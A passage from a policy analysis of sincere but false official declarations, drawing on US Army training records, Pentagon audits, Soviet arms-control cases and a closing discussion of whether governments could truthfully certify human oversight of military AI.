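| Half the non-mission training dropped | about 276 | 256 | about 20 days short |
| All the non-mission training dropped | 254 | 256 | 2 days to spare |

If these figures are right, a company that reported full compliance must have skipped or shortened about 41 days of training, however hard its captain worked. Some of the 100 or so certificates must therefore have been false, but the figures do not show which ones.

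The 2002 figures depend on the panel's estimates, so they don't quite prove on their own that every certificate of full compliance was false. The requirements would have fitted into 256 days if they took 14 per cent less time than the panel thought, or if the company worked 11.6 hours on every available day. One exercise might also have satisfied two requirements. But in 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations to see how companies coped with the mandatory tasks in the Army's deployment cycle, and the companies at all 16 were unable to complete everything. Together, the two findings make it very hard to believe that any company met every requirement.

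Wong's team also interviewed more than 180 company commanders, who said they chose what to drop and usually dropped non-mission training. One described pulling out the tag that lists the Army's values, telling his soldiers to live by it and cancelling the class. These interviews were about what commanders skipped, while the evidence that officers then certified the skipped training as complete comes from the 2015 study.

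### From the company to the Pentagon

If ten companies each finish 85 per cent of their training but report 100, their battalion will report 100 to the brigade, which will report 100 to the division. Honest mistakes partly cancel out when a headquarters adds up many reports, because some are too high and others too low. These reports are all too high, so adding more companies makes the total look more reliable without making it more accurate.

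A captain who truthfully reported 85 per cent would stand out as the only one who had failed. Several officers told Wong and Gerras that they were competing for their careers in a shrinking army and did not want to be that captain. Iraqi commanders who sent Saddam Hussein false readiness reports had far more to fear, but the prospect of a bad evaluation was evidently enough to make American officers report falsely.

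The deadlines also made accurate reporting difficult. One brigade commander's weekly report was due on Friday, so his battalions reported on Thursday and their companies on Wednesday. The companies therefore had to describe events that had not happened yet.

Senior leaders may not have been fooled. Army staff in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance figures, and one admitted that he had submitted false ones earlier in his career. A general who has risen through this system knows that the numbers are too high, but not which ones or by how much. If he signs a summary anyway, he is practicing a mild form of deliberate ignorance. He is not exactly lying about any particular company, but he is hardly being sincere.

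The figures also reach people who have never commanded a company, because the Army uses them to answer questions from Congress and the civilian leadership. A slide showing 100 per cent does not include the staff's private doubts, so a defence secretary who repeated the figure to a foreign government could well be sincere.

### Nine failed audits

Poor records can also make a report unreliable, even when nobody has lied. The Defense Department (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has failed a full financial audit every year since the first one in 2018.

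The auditors select transactions and look for the documents that support them, and they visit storage sites to count what is there. This is partly to check whether the recorded items exist and whether all existing items are recorded, much as the IAEA checks whether a nuclear declaration is correct and complete. More than 1,600 auditors worked on the accounts for fiscal year 2025, according to the department's inspector general (DoW OIG, *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained*, 2026). They often found that documents were missing, incomplete or inconsistent.

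The auditors issued a "disclaimer of opinion" each time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that they could not express an overall opinion because the financial information was not reliable enough. They did not conclude that the accounts were wrong or that anyone had stolen money. For 2025 the DoW OIG listed 26 material weaknesses, which are serious gaps that could let errors go unnoticed. In the second half of that year, the department made more than $859 billion of accounting adjustments. These include routine corrections, so the total does not measure missing money, but the auditors treated the lack of documents for such changes as one of the 26 weaknesses.

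In some cases, the books left out things that existed. RedState's *Pentagon Passes Major Audit Milestone As Hegseth Drives Accountability Push* (2026), a partisan but in this case useful article, reports that auditors in 2018 found $126 million of unrecorded spare parts in a warehouse at a naval air station in Jacksonville, Florida. Apparently nobody had known the warehouse existed.

The F-35 fighter is the largest recent example. The American services and their foreign partners share a pool of about 26 million spare parts, worth some $31 billion and held at more than 700 sites. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails another audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass* (2025) reported that in 2025 the auditors could not estimate how much the missing records distorted the department's accounts.

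The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the pool again in November 2026. It found that about 17,000 parts under repair or maintenance, worth at least $1.3 billion, were not in the department's property system. According to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*, the contractors usually had their own records, though these might also be wrong.

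According to UA.News' *US auditors find gaps in accounting for $31B in F-35 parts*, Asif Khan, who directs this work at the GAO, said the department lacks reliable data on where F-35 parts are, how many there are and what condition they are in, but a part missing from the database is not necessarily lost. In some cases neither the department nor its main contractors know where a subcontractor's storage site is, so inspectors cannot visit it. RedState goes further than Khan, saying that all 26 million parts "could not be accounted for", which makes the problem sound like a huge theft.

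The Vanguard USA's *GAO* quotes Khan as saying that the department does not know when a part is lost unless staff at the site report it. Even reported losses could remain unexplained. One contractor lost more than a million parts worth over $85 million between 2018 and 2022, and in March 2026 the F-35 office still did not know what had happened to them.

### False entries and missing records

An officer who certifies that his soldiers took a course they never took knows that the certificate is false. A superior could learn the truth by asking him in private and promising not to punish him, which is roughly what Wong and Gerras did. But if nobody recorded where an F-35 part went, the department can find it only by searching its warehouses, and it can do that only if it knows where they are.

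False entries are also harder to notice than missing documents. An auditor would probably see nothing wrong with the nine certificates from the online course. The department's embarrassing audit failures at least show that its figures are unreliable, whereas a training record showing full compliance gives no such warning. If a leader believes that record, people who knew it was false have misled him. A leader who relies on the F-35 inventory is instead repeating information that nobody around him could have checked.

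The two problems can also make each other worse. One officer told Wong and Gerras that units arriving in a war zone would falsely report equipment missing so that the Army would replace it. The equipment they still had would then be on nobody's books. Another officer, a captain, joked that an audit of the Army would find most of what it was supposed to own, but that an "antenna" might turn out to be a piece of plastic with the right serial number, a substitution that counting would not reveal.

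### Replies and reforms

The Army's own college published the 2015 study, with a foreword that called its argument compelling. Some readers agreed and others felt it insulted the officer corps, according to RallyPoint's *Army's paradox*. Wong and Gerras wanted a central authority to weigh the total burden of requirements before it reached units, and leaders who would accept honest reports of 85 per cent compliance. They also proposed that the Army check minor matters by sampling or auditing instead of asking for an officer's word. This seems the most practical of their ideas, because a signature is very weak evidence when officers cannot realistically refuse to sign.

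Congress requires the Defense Department to get a clean audit opinion by 31 December 2028, meaning that auditors must find its financial statements fairly presented. On 16 November 2026 the department failed its ninth straight audit, although its chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that 14 of its 25 separately audited parts had passed, up from 11. The 14 held 56 per cent of the department's assets, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*.

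Hurst's claim was slightly premature. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* reports 12 clean opinions so far and says the department expects four more by February 2027. In Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), the department concedes that its figure for the assets covered includes opinions it has not yet received.

To prepare for audits, the department also plans to combine the 25 sets of statements into eight, and it is using AI tools to match records. From fiscal year 2027 an outside accounting firm will do the audit under the inspector general's supervision, according to DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*. Auditors used to begin by testing the department's internal checks, which would have let them examine smaller samples if the checks had worked. They will now test the balances directly and travel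 to every significant installation to count what is there.

This may well produce a clean opinion by 2028, but the DoW OIG warns that it will not necessarily fix the underlying weaknesses. Thousands of people counting inventory can establish that the books were right on the closing date, but their count is much weaker evidence that a figure taken from the same systems six months later is right.

The GAO also found no document that lets the official in charge of the department's finances force the Army, Navy and Air Force to follow the rules he writes. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* reports that the GAO asked Hegseth, the defence secretary, to grant "unambiguous authority". The department only partly agreed. But it accepted all four of the GAO's recommendations on the F-35, and it is preparing a full inventory of the parts by March 2027.

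### How far this applies elsewhere

All of this evidence comes from one country, and the interviews mostly from one of its services. A naval policy website that reprinted Wong and Gerras's study as *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* noted that the problem was not confined to the Army, but that is an editor's opinion, not a second study. The United States is also unusually willing to publish its own failures, so a country that never let outsiders audit its army or interview its captains might have a much worse problem and still look much better.

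The frequency of false certificates in the US armed forces therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other armed forces. But any organisation that demands more than people have time to do, and refuses to accept that some of it was not done, will receive false reports. The problem is older than online courses and slides. War College researchers called inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970, during the Vietnam War.

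It is less clear whether officers would treat an arms control declaration as casually as an online course. They told Wong and Gerras that they took care over reports that mattered, and most would probably include a treaty declaration among those if they knew they were contributing to one. But a captain who supplies one line of a national return, or of an inventory of military AI, may think it is just another routine spreadsheet for headquarters.

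## What the cases share and how the falsehoods came out

In two of the seven cases the leader clearly lied: Gorbachev about biological weapons from May 1990, and Saddam Hussein in Iraq's declarations until 1995. In the other five, subordinates knew more than the leader did. The confidence ratings in the table are high where documents or recordings from the time show what the leader knew, medium where the evidence is mainly testimony, and low where the judgement is inferred from circumstances.

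| Case | Statement and audience | Who knew it was untrue | Leader's knowledge (confidence) | Motive below | How the truth emerged, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | No such weapons; to Western governments, 1990 | Zaikov, Shevardnadze, the generals, Biopreparat's managers | Gorbachev knew of the weapons from May 1990 (high), probably earlier (low) | Protecting the programme and earlier denials | Pasechnik's defection, 14 years after the treaty was ratified |
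| Russia's return of 1992 | A short account of past work; to treaty members | Officials and managers from the old programme | Yeltsin was probably sincere at first, then did not ask (low) | Protecting jobs, institutes and funding | Western governments already knew part of it; the military institutes never opened |
| Iraq's army | Units and new weapons were ready; to Saddam himself | Commanders, the defence minister, arms officials | Saddam was misled about particular units (medium) | Fear, and rewards for good news | Captured papers and prisoners, after up to eight years |
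| Iraq's disclosures | Full declarations; to the United Nations | Saddam, Kamel and Aziz until 1995; by 2003, whoever had kept papers | Saddam lied until 1995 (high); by 2003 leaders could not check (medium) | Fear of Saddam, hope of selling documents | Inspectors and Kamel's defection, within four years; hidden papers, after the invasion |
| CIA toxins | Disposal "virtually complete"; to Nixon, 1973 | Gordon and two colleagues | Helms thought the toxins were gone, and Nixon had probably never heard of them (medium) | Attachment to costly research | An internal search, after five years |
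| South Korea | Laser research used no nuclear material; to the IAEA, 2004 | About 14 scientists and the head of their institute | Ministers were probably unaware of the laser work (medium); unclear for the plutonium (low) | Curiosity and ambition | Wider reporting duties, after four years; for the plutonium, samples after 15 |
| US training records | All training done; to headquarters and Congress | Captains and many of their superiors | Generals distrusted the figures, but a defence secretary could believe them (low) | Careers, and too little time | Interviews published in 2015, 45 years after Army researchers called false reporting "rampant" |

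The seven cases come from only four countries, and the Soviet and Russian ones concern the same programme, so they are not fully independent evidence. The motives still vary a good deal, and fear of a violent ruler explains only the Iraqi cases.

### Bad news on the way up

In the Soviet and CIA cases, secrecy kept facts even from the men at the top. At the CIA, it also kept Nixon's written order from the chemist who looked after the toxins.

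Hierarchies also lose information that is not secret. The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), explained why. An official receives more information than he can pass on, and because he wants promotion, he tends to pass on what his superior would like to hear. His superior does the same, so small distortions add up as reports move up the hierarchy.

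Suppose that news of a problem must pass through five officials to reach the leader, and that each passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it gets there is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The leader would therefore miss about two problems in three, even though no official is especially dishonest.

This calculation assumes that each official decides independently. In practice, officials who keep quiet about something often do so for the same reason. Suppose instead that four problems in five are ordinary and officials usually report them, while the fifth is dangerous to mention. These figures are invented, but they keep the average at 0.8:

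| Type of problem | Share of all problems | Chance that each official passes it on | Chance that it reaches the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.95 | 77% |
| Dangerous | 20% | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| All | 100% | 0.80 on average | 62% |

The leader now hears about 62 per cent of problems, nearly twice as many as before, so he may reasonably feel well informed even though only one dangerous problem in 3,125 reaches him.

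Extra channels would help a great deal if officials decided independently. With ten separate chains of five officials, and each official passing the problem on with probability 0.8, at least one report would arrive 98 per cent of the time. For a dangerous problem, at least one would arrive 0.3 per cent of the time. Saddam's many security organisations were extra channels of this kind, and they seem to have told him little about the state of his tanks.

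A leader can also infer less from hearing nothing when his subordinates' silence is correlated. If he thinks there is an even chance that a hidden programme exists, and ten independent reporting chains report nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 2 per cent. But if everyone is afraid to mention such a programme, he should leave it at almost exactly 50 per cent.

Downs discussed several remedies, including outside sources of information and ways around the middle of the hierarchy. If a junior official could bypass the chain and write directly to the leader, with the same one-in-five chance of daring to do so, the dangerous problem would get through 625 times as often. Downs also expected superiors to correct for the bias in what they hear, as the American generals did with training figures, but that works badly if they don't know the size of the bias.

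The model of a long chain fits the US Army well but the Soviet Union in 1990 rather badly. Zaikov was one step from Gorbachev and wrote the slanted letter himself. More honest reports from the laboratories would have made no difference unless they had bypassed him.

### Fear, loyalty and earlier lies

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell whether they support him, because his enemies have every reason to sound loyal. Wintrobe was writing about political support, but the same reasoning applies to military readiness. If commanders were too afraid to report broken tanks, Saddam could learn little from being told that a tank was ready.

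The American training records show that even quite mild punishment for bad news can have an effect, particularly if the person reporting thinks the matter is trivial. Severe punishment can also make people distrust a genuine order to disclose, as some of Saddam's staff did by 2003.

Lying out of loyalty to a programme is harder to deal with than lying out of fear, because leniency does not necessarily bring out the truth. An amnesty might have persuaded American captains to admit to missed training, but it would have offered little to Gordon, who wanted to save years of research, or to Biopreparat's managers, who had an organisation to preserve.

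Officials can maintain a falsehood after its original purpose has gone because they fear exposing earlier lies. Iraq kept denying its biological weapons for four years after destroying them, and Yazov opposed even a limited exchange with the Americans partly because it would contradict earlier denials.

A new leader is best placed to break this pattern, since he can blame the lie on his predecessors. Yeltsin did so in 1992, but he left the details to officials who would have had to confess their own part in it.

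### Leaders who did not ask and records nobody kept

Neither Helms nor Gorbachev pressed for the facts, but only Gorbachev's failure looks like deliberate ignorance, because repeated foreign complaints had given him reason to ask, while Helms had no particular reason to doubt his officers. The South Korean science ministry is an intermediate case, since the inspectors' requests to see the laser centre should have prompted it to ask questions.

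Leaders can find it convenient not to ask, because once they know, they have to decide what to do. A president who confirms that his generals are breaking a treaty has to confront them, tell foreign governments or knowingly join in the deception.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, in which its leader means to keep the agreement but cannot get the necessary support at home. Putnam was mainly interested in ratification, which he defined broadly enough to include cooperation from bureaucracies. Yeltsin's promise to end the biological weapons programme fits the description of involuntary defection if he meant it and his generals ignored him. The ministers who pleaded with their own staff in Iraq in 2003 fit it even better.

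Secrecy complicates Putnam's account, because a leader may not know that his state has defected. If he finds out and does nothing, the defection gradually becomes voluntary. Other governments will struggle to tell these situations apart, and a leader who never meant to keep his promise can blame the generals.

Missing records make accurate declarations difficult even when everybody has become honest. Iraq could not account for the weapons it had secretly destroyed, Russian officials in 1992 may have had few papers left to search, and the Pentagon had never recorded some of its F-35 parts.

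### Testing a plea of ignorance: the Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1989 the Soviet government confessed to breaking another treaty but claimed ignorance, a claim that outsiders can check unusually well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior might help to guide interceptors.

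In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed.

On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the leadership had needed some time "to get acquainted with the whole truth". The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw* (1989) reported that he put this time at four years, which would cover nearly all of Gorbachev's time in power up to then. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) took him to imply that the military had misled the civilians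 about the radar's purpose.

Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who had taken part in arms negotiations, on how the government chose the site. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure. After much debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision towards Krasnoyarsk, mainly because it was cheaper. The participants did not expect serious political trouble.

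The CIA had reached much the same explanation in a secret report of June 1986. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published the report with several Soviet papers on the radar. The Soviet participants and the CIA had very different interests, so their agreement on the explanation is good evidence for it.

The government approved the construction plan in September 1979, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). It hoped to avoid the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking one. This label was partly true, since the radar would also have tracked objects in space, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. A diplomat who knew only about the space-tracking function could have defended the label in good faith.

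Shevardnadze and Gorbachev may have begun in that position. In 1979 they were junior members of the Politburo, and Shevardnadze said in the same speech that they had learned of the invasion of Afghanistan from radio and press reports. Quite possibly, nobody had told them why the radar was in the wrong place.

The leaders could not have remained ignorant for four years, however. The treaty was public, and the Americans kept telling them where the radar was and which way it faced. They needed inside information only to learn its purpose, and their own officials had it. In a Central Committee reference note of 24 December 1986, partly published by the National Security Archive, Katayev wrote that the radar did contradict the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He prepared such notes for his superiors in the defence department, so this one does not prove that Shevardnadze knew.

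Shevardnadze signed a memorandum of 21 November 1987, available from the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, with Zaikov, Yazov, the KGB chairman and two others. They proposed trading a moratorium on work at Krasnoyarsk for a similar one on an American radar in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

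Hoffman calls Shevardnadze's claim of late discovery "dubious" because Shevardnadze had signed this memorandum two years before. That is fair, though the signatories did not concede a violation. They put the word "violation" in quotation marks and complained that American radars broke the treaty too. But they also wrote that all "other" American accusations were false, which would be odd wording if they thought this one was false as well.

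The evidence from 1988 is stronger. In July Viktor Karpov, who ran arms control at Shevardnadze's ministry, publicly denied any violation and said the radar was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In August, at a lunch alone with the American official William Burns, he said the Soviets recognised that the radar was in the wrong location, according to an account in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The account is second-hand, since Burns reported by telephone to an official who passed it on to the White House, but it is hard to see why either American would have invented the remark.

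Shevardnadze's ministry therefore knew the essential fact at least 14 months before his speech. He may have been telling the truth about 1985 and perhaps part of 1986. After that, the leadership spent much of its time trying to get something in return for giving up the radar, or to keep it under another name. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze proposes turning it into some kind of centre and assures the Americans that his side is "very sincere" about solving the problem.

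In one line of the 1989 speech, Shevardnadze came closer to admitting that the leaders had not tried to find out. "We should have become interested in who made the decision," he said, referring to the construction and its cost.

The violation does not seem to have been worth the trouble. Podvig argues that the gap in radar coverage posed little danger, because only American submarine missiles could have exploited it, and they were unsuited to a disarming first strike. The confession did not mark a general change in policy. Shevardnadze told parliament it was important not to hide mistakes, but nine months later he was due to deliver a prepared denial of the biological weapons programme to Baker.

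### How outsiders found out

A satellite was able to detect the Krasnoyarsk radar without anyone in Moscow telling the truth, because the building was ten storeys high. No satellite could have found 11 grams of toxin in a freezer or 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, or established what Biopreparat's institutes were growing.

Defectors can supply the missing explanation without the leader's permission. Pasechnik told the British what his institute really did, and Kamel's flight helped frighten Iraq into handing over boxes of papers. But governments cannot plan for a defector, and compartmentation limits what he knows. He may also exaggerate to make himself more valuable. Kuntsevich claimed that Pasechnik had done this, though the claim was not very believable.

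Captured archives are better evidence of what people said in private, and they too do not depend on the leader's honesty. But foreign governments got Iraq's archive by invading the country, so the records of Saddam telling his colleagues the weapons were gone became available only after the war over those weapons had begun. Katayev's collection became public without an invasion because one official kept his papers. But Hoffman published the documents about 20 years after the events, too late to help anybody negotiating with Gorbachev.

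South Korea's experience under the Additional Protocol is more encouraging, because the prospect of wider inspections was enough to make KAERI confess. The ministry still had to report what it had heard, so its leaders' honesty helped, but keeping quiet would have been a considerable risk. Russia, by contrast, left most of its civilian programme out of its 1992 declaration on biological weapons, which no inspectors would check. A wider duty to report seems to help mainly when officials expect somebody to check.

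The CIA's internal search depended most on honest leadership, because two directors had to ask and Colby then had to report the result. But once the search had a lead, it took only a few weeks. Admissions came much more slowly when outsiders detected the violation. South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment more than six years after inspectors found particles in its laboratory, and the Soviet Union admitted the radar violation more than six years after the satellite detected it.

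To expose the false training records, Wong and Gerras needed the Army to let them talk to officers and publish the results, but they did not need generals to be honest about the records. A leader may tolerate such research even if he would rather not hear the results. Nobody could have conducted such interviews in Saddam's Iraq. The officers also talked because they had little to fear and thought their offences minor. Officers hiding a banned weapon would probably have said less.

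The internal search was the only route that could not begin unless the leader wanted the truth. On the other routes, he could still often delay the admission for years.

A refusal to admit outsiders is also weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. In 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test site where the Pentagon claimed the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. Hoffman found that the Central Committee rejected the idea after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Americans visited in July 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers comparable to ordinary industrial ones. Soviet officials were hiding a weakness, and their secrecy made the American accusation more believable.

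### The cases nobody has found

The table above can include only falsehoods that came out, so it cannot show how common false declarations are. Seven known cases would imply about 70 in total if one in ten comes to light, but only ten if seven in ten do. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the table does not list every known case.

The cases that stayed hidden probably also differ from the known ones. Iraq lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States and South Korea were fairly open to questions from outside. A stable, secretive government that refused wider inspections and had no defectors would be missing from the table however much it lied. Small programmes are probably under-represented too, because they employ fewer people who might talk. The CIA's toxin is an exception, but it had once belonged to a larger project that employees still remembered.

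The selection also affects how often leaders appear to have been deceived. A leader caught in a false statement has a good reason to say that his officials misled him, so leaders in exposed cases claim ignorance more often than they were actually ignorant. But if officials deceive a leader and nobody ever finds out, he makes no such claim, because he still believes what they told him.

It is also hard to say how much each cause raises the risk. Many ministries keep secrets, punish unwelcome news and have poor archives, yet some of them presumably submit accurate declarations. To measure the effect of secrecy, for example, a researcher would need to compare secret programmes that governments declared falsely with ones they declared truthfully. Historians have much less reason to write about the truthful declarations, and many of the relevant files are still closed.

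## Could a certificate of military AI oversight be sincere and false?

Governments that want some assurance about each other's military AI, but will not let foreigners examine their own, could exchange certificates. Each would sign a statement that its military AI is under human oversight, meaning that identified people can understand, approve, stop and answer for what every system does. The others would accept the statement without inspecting the systems. Like the declarations about germs and uranium, a certificate could be false because officials hid things or lost track of them. It could also be false without anyone in the government knowing, including the people who built the system.

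### Who has proposed this

No government or researcher seems to have published exactly this proposal, but a few ideas come close. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that Trager and colleagues suggested having an international organisation certify the national agencies that license civilian AI, so no government would be vouching for itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a voluntary consortium of states that would jointly define "sufficient oversight" of AI weapons in technical terms. A certificate could then refer to a precise standard, though the standard alone would not show that anyone had met it.

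Other specialists prefer inspections. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think states could ban some military uses of AI if the ban were clear and each state could check on the others. Their suggestions include intrusive inspections and limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a drone's size or payload. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes ways for a third party to inspect a military system and find out whether it contains any AI.

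The closest existing arrangement to such a certificate is probably the yearly declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention. That precedent is not encouraging, because Russian officials left most of their civilian germ-weapons programme out of the declaration in 1992.

### The rules a certificate would refer to

The United States publishes many of its rules on military AI, so it is the easiest country in which to see what a signature would mean. The Pentagon issued its main rule, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to DOD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a weapon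 is exempt, the directive requires senior officials to approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

The directive requires less than many people assume. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and that it exempted cyber weapons. An official described the revised version as "a clarification, not a major change". An American defence secretary could therefore truthfully certify compliance for a weapon that attacks without anyone approving the particular strike, and a foreign government might read the certificate as a promise that this never happens.

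On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, and ordered annual reviews. By early December there was still no public sign of the new version, so anyone certifying compliance then would have been relying on a text that the president wanted changed. Trump also cancelled National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's AI policy for national security agencies. He ordered a replacement policy with reporting requirements, and a classified annex that foreign governments will presumably not see.

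Trump's memorandum requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it as needed, but they don't have to approve anything beforehand. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not the choice of targets. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the text "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

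The defence secretary must tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive by the department, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. He has to explain the reason, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver will last.

The main international text that Washington has promoted is weaker. The State Department proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. Under the original version, states "should maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The declaration is not binding, and it describes what states should do, so a government that endorses it does not certify that it has done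 any of those things. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) notes that many states wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that can kill people.

### Systems missing from the list

Nobody can certify that all of a country's military AI is under oversight without a list of it. The Pentagon's first AI inventory left out classified activities, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The omission was understandable in a first attempt, and officials said later phases would fix it.

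The GAO recommended a roadmap for the inventory and has since closed that recommendation because the Pentagon supplied one, with estimated completion dates. The closure means that the Pentagon has a plan, but the GAO did not say that the inventory was complete.

The GAO's recommendation that the department define who is responsible for what in its AI work is still open. In September 2024, officials expected to publish a charter for the chief AI office by October, and then a directive on everyone's roles. The charter came out in November, but the directive had not appeared by August 2025, when the department reorganised the office. In August 2026, officials expected to finish by April 2027, five years after the GAO made the recommendation.

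GAO found in another review that the department has not fully worked out which employees count as AI staff. The department planned to label their jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. A ministry that cannot identify all its AI staff will struggle to ask all of them about their work.

Any list also goes out of date. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The military rate may be different, but if use doubles in a year, a list that was complete in January covers at most half of the systems in use by December. Keeping inventories current is a problem outside the military too. GAO has recommended that twelve federal agencies fully implement AI requirements such as planning annual inventory updates.

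Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to take over its scattered drone efforts and begin operating by October 2027. A single headquarters may eventually produce a better list of systems, but during the transfer two offices could each assume that the other had reported a system. This is a real risk because the department has failed nine audits in a row and cannot locate all of its spare parts.

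### Programmes the signatory may not see

Compartmentation can keep a system off the inventory even when every official obeys the rules, because the person compiling it may not be cleared to know about the system. A defence minister can probably demand access to any programme in his ministry, but he has to know that it exists. He may also leave the signing to a deputy who has fewer clearances. The gap in the Pentagon's first inventory is only indirect evidence of this problem, because a minister may know all about a programme that his staff leave off an unclassified list.

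Intelligence agencies are a further difficulty. Trump addressed his memorandum separately to the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA, and a defence secretary cannot vouch for what the CIA does. If the certificate covered only "military" AI, the CIA could omit an armed drone without anyone lying. One excuse for keeping the CIA's shellfish toxin in 1970 was that Nixon's order referred to military programmes.

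A government could reduce this risk by naming the organisations and levels of secrecy that its certificate covers. Other governments would then know what it had left out, which might be why its generals would object.

### Definitions that stretch and software that changes

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. "Oversight" is at least as vague. Consider a gun that shoots at incoming drones unless its operator presses a button within two seconds. One official could say that the gun is under human oversight because somebody is watching and can stop it. Another could object that two seconds is too short for anybody to understand what he is stopping. Both would be sincere, and the first could sign a certificate that does not define "oversight".

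The Pentagon's own statements allow for widely varying degrees of human oversight. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting manual without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

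The manual does not contradict the official, who was describing the present. But he could repeat his assurance after the new systems entered service if he counted fewer decisions as "critical". The manual also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them.

Software updates can make a true certificate false. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. An office that compares each monthly update with the previous one, rather than with the approved version, may never find a substantial difference. If each update changes the software's output in a random 2 per cent of test cases, then after two years the output will have changed at least once in about 38 per cent of cases.

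With better records, a certificate could name the exact version of each AI system it covers. Trump's memorandum says that no company should be able to materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A human must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security. But the September rules concern the use of AI to write and test software, so they do not settle when a weapon has changed enough to need another review.

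Waivers further loosen what counts as compliance. In a civilian example, a 2026 Department of Homeland Security policy allows the chief AI officer to waive any of the policy's requirements, "including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and cannot override the law. The department could still accurately certify that it complies with its AI policy while using AI in a way that the policy prohibits.

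### Approval that exists only on paper

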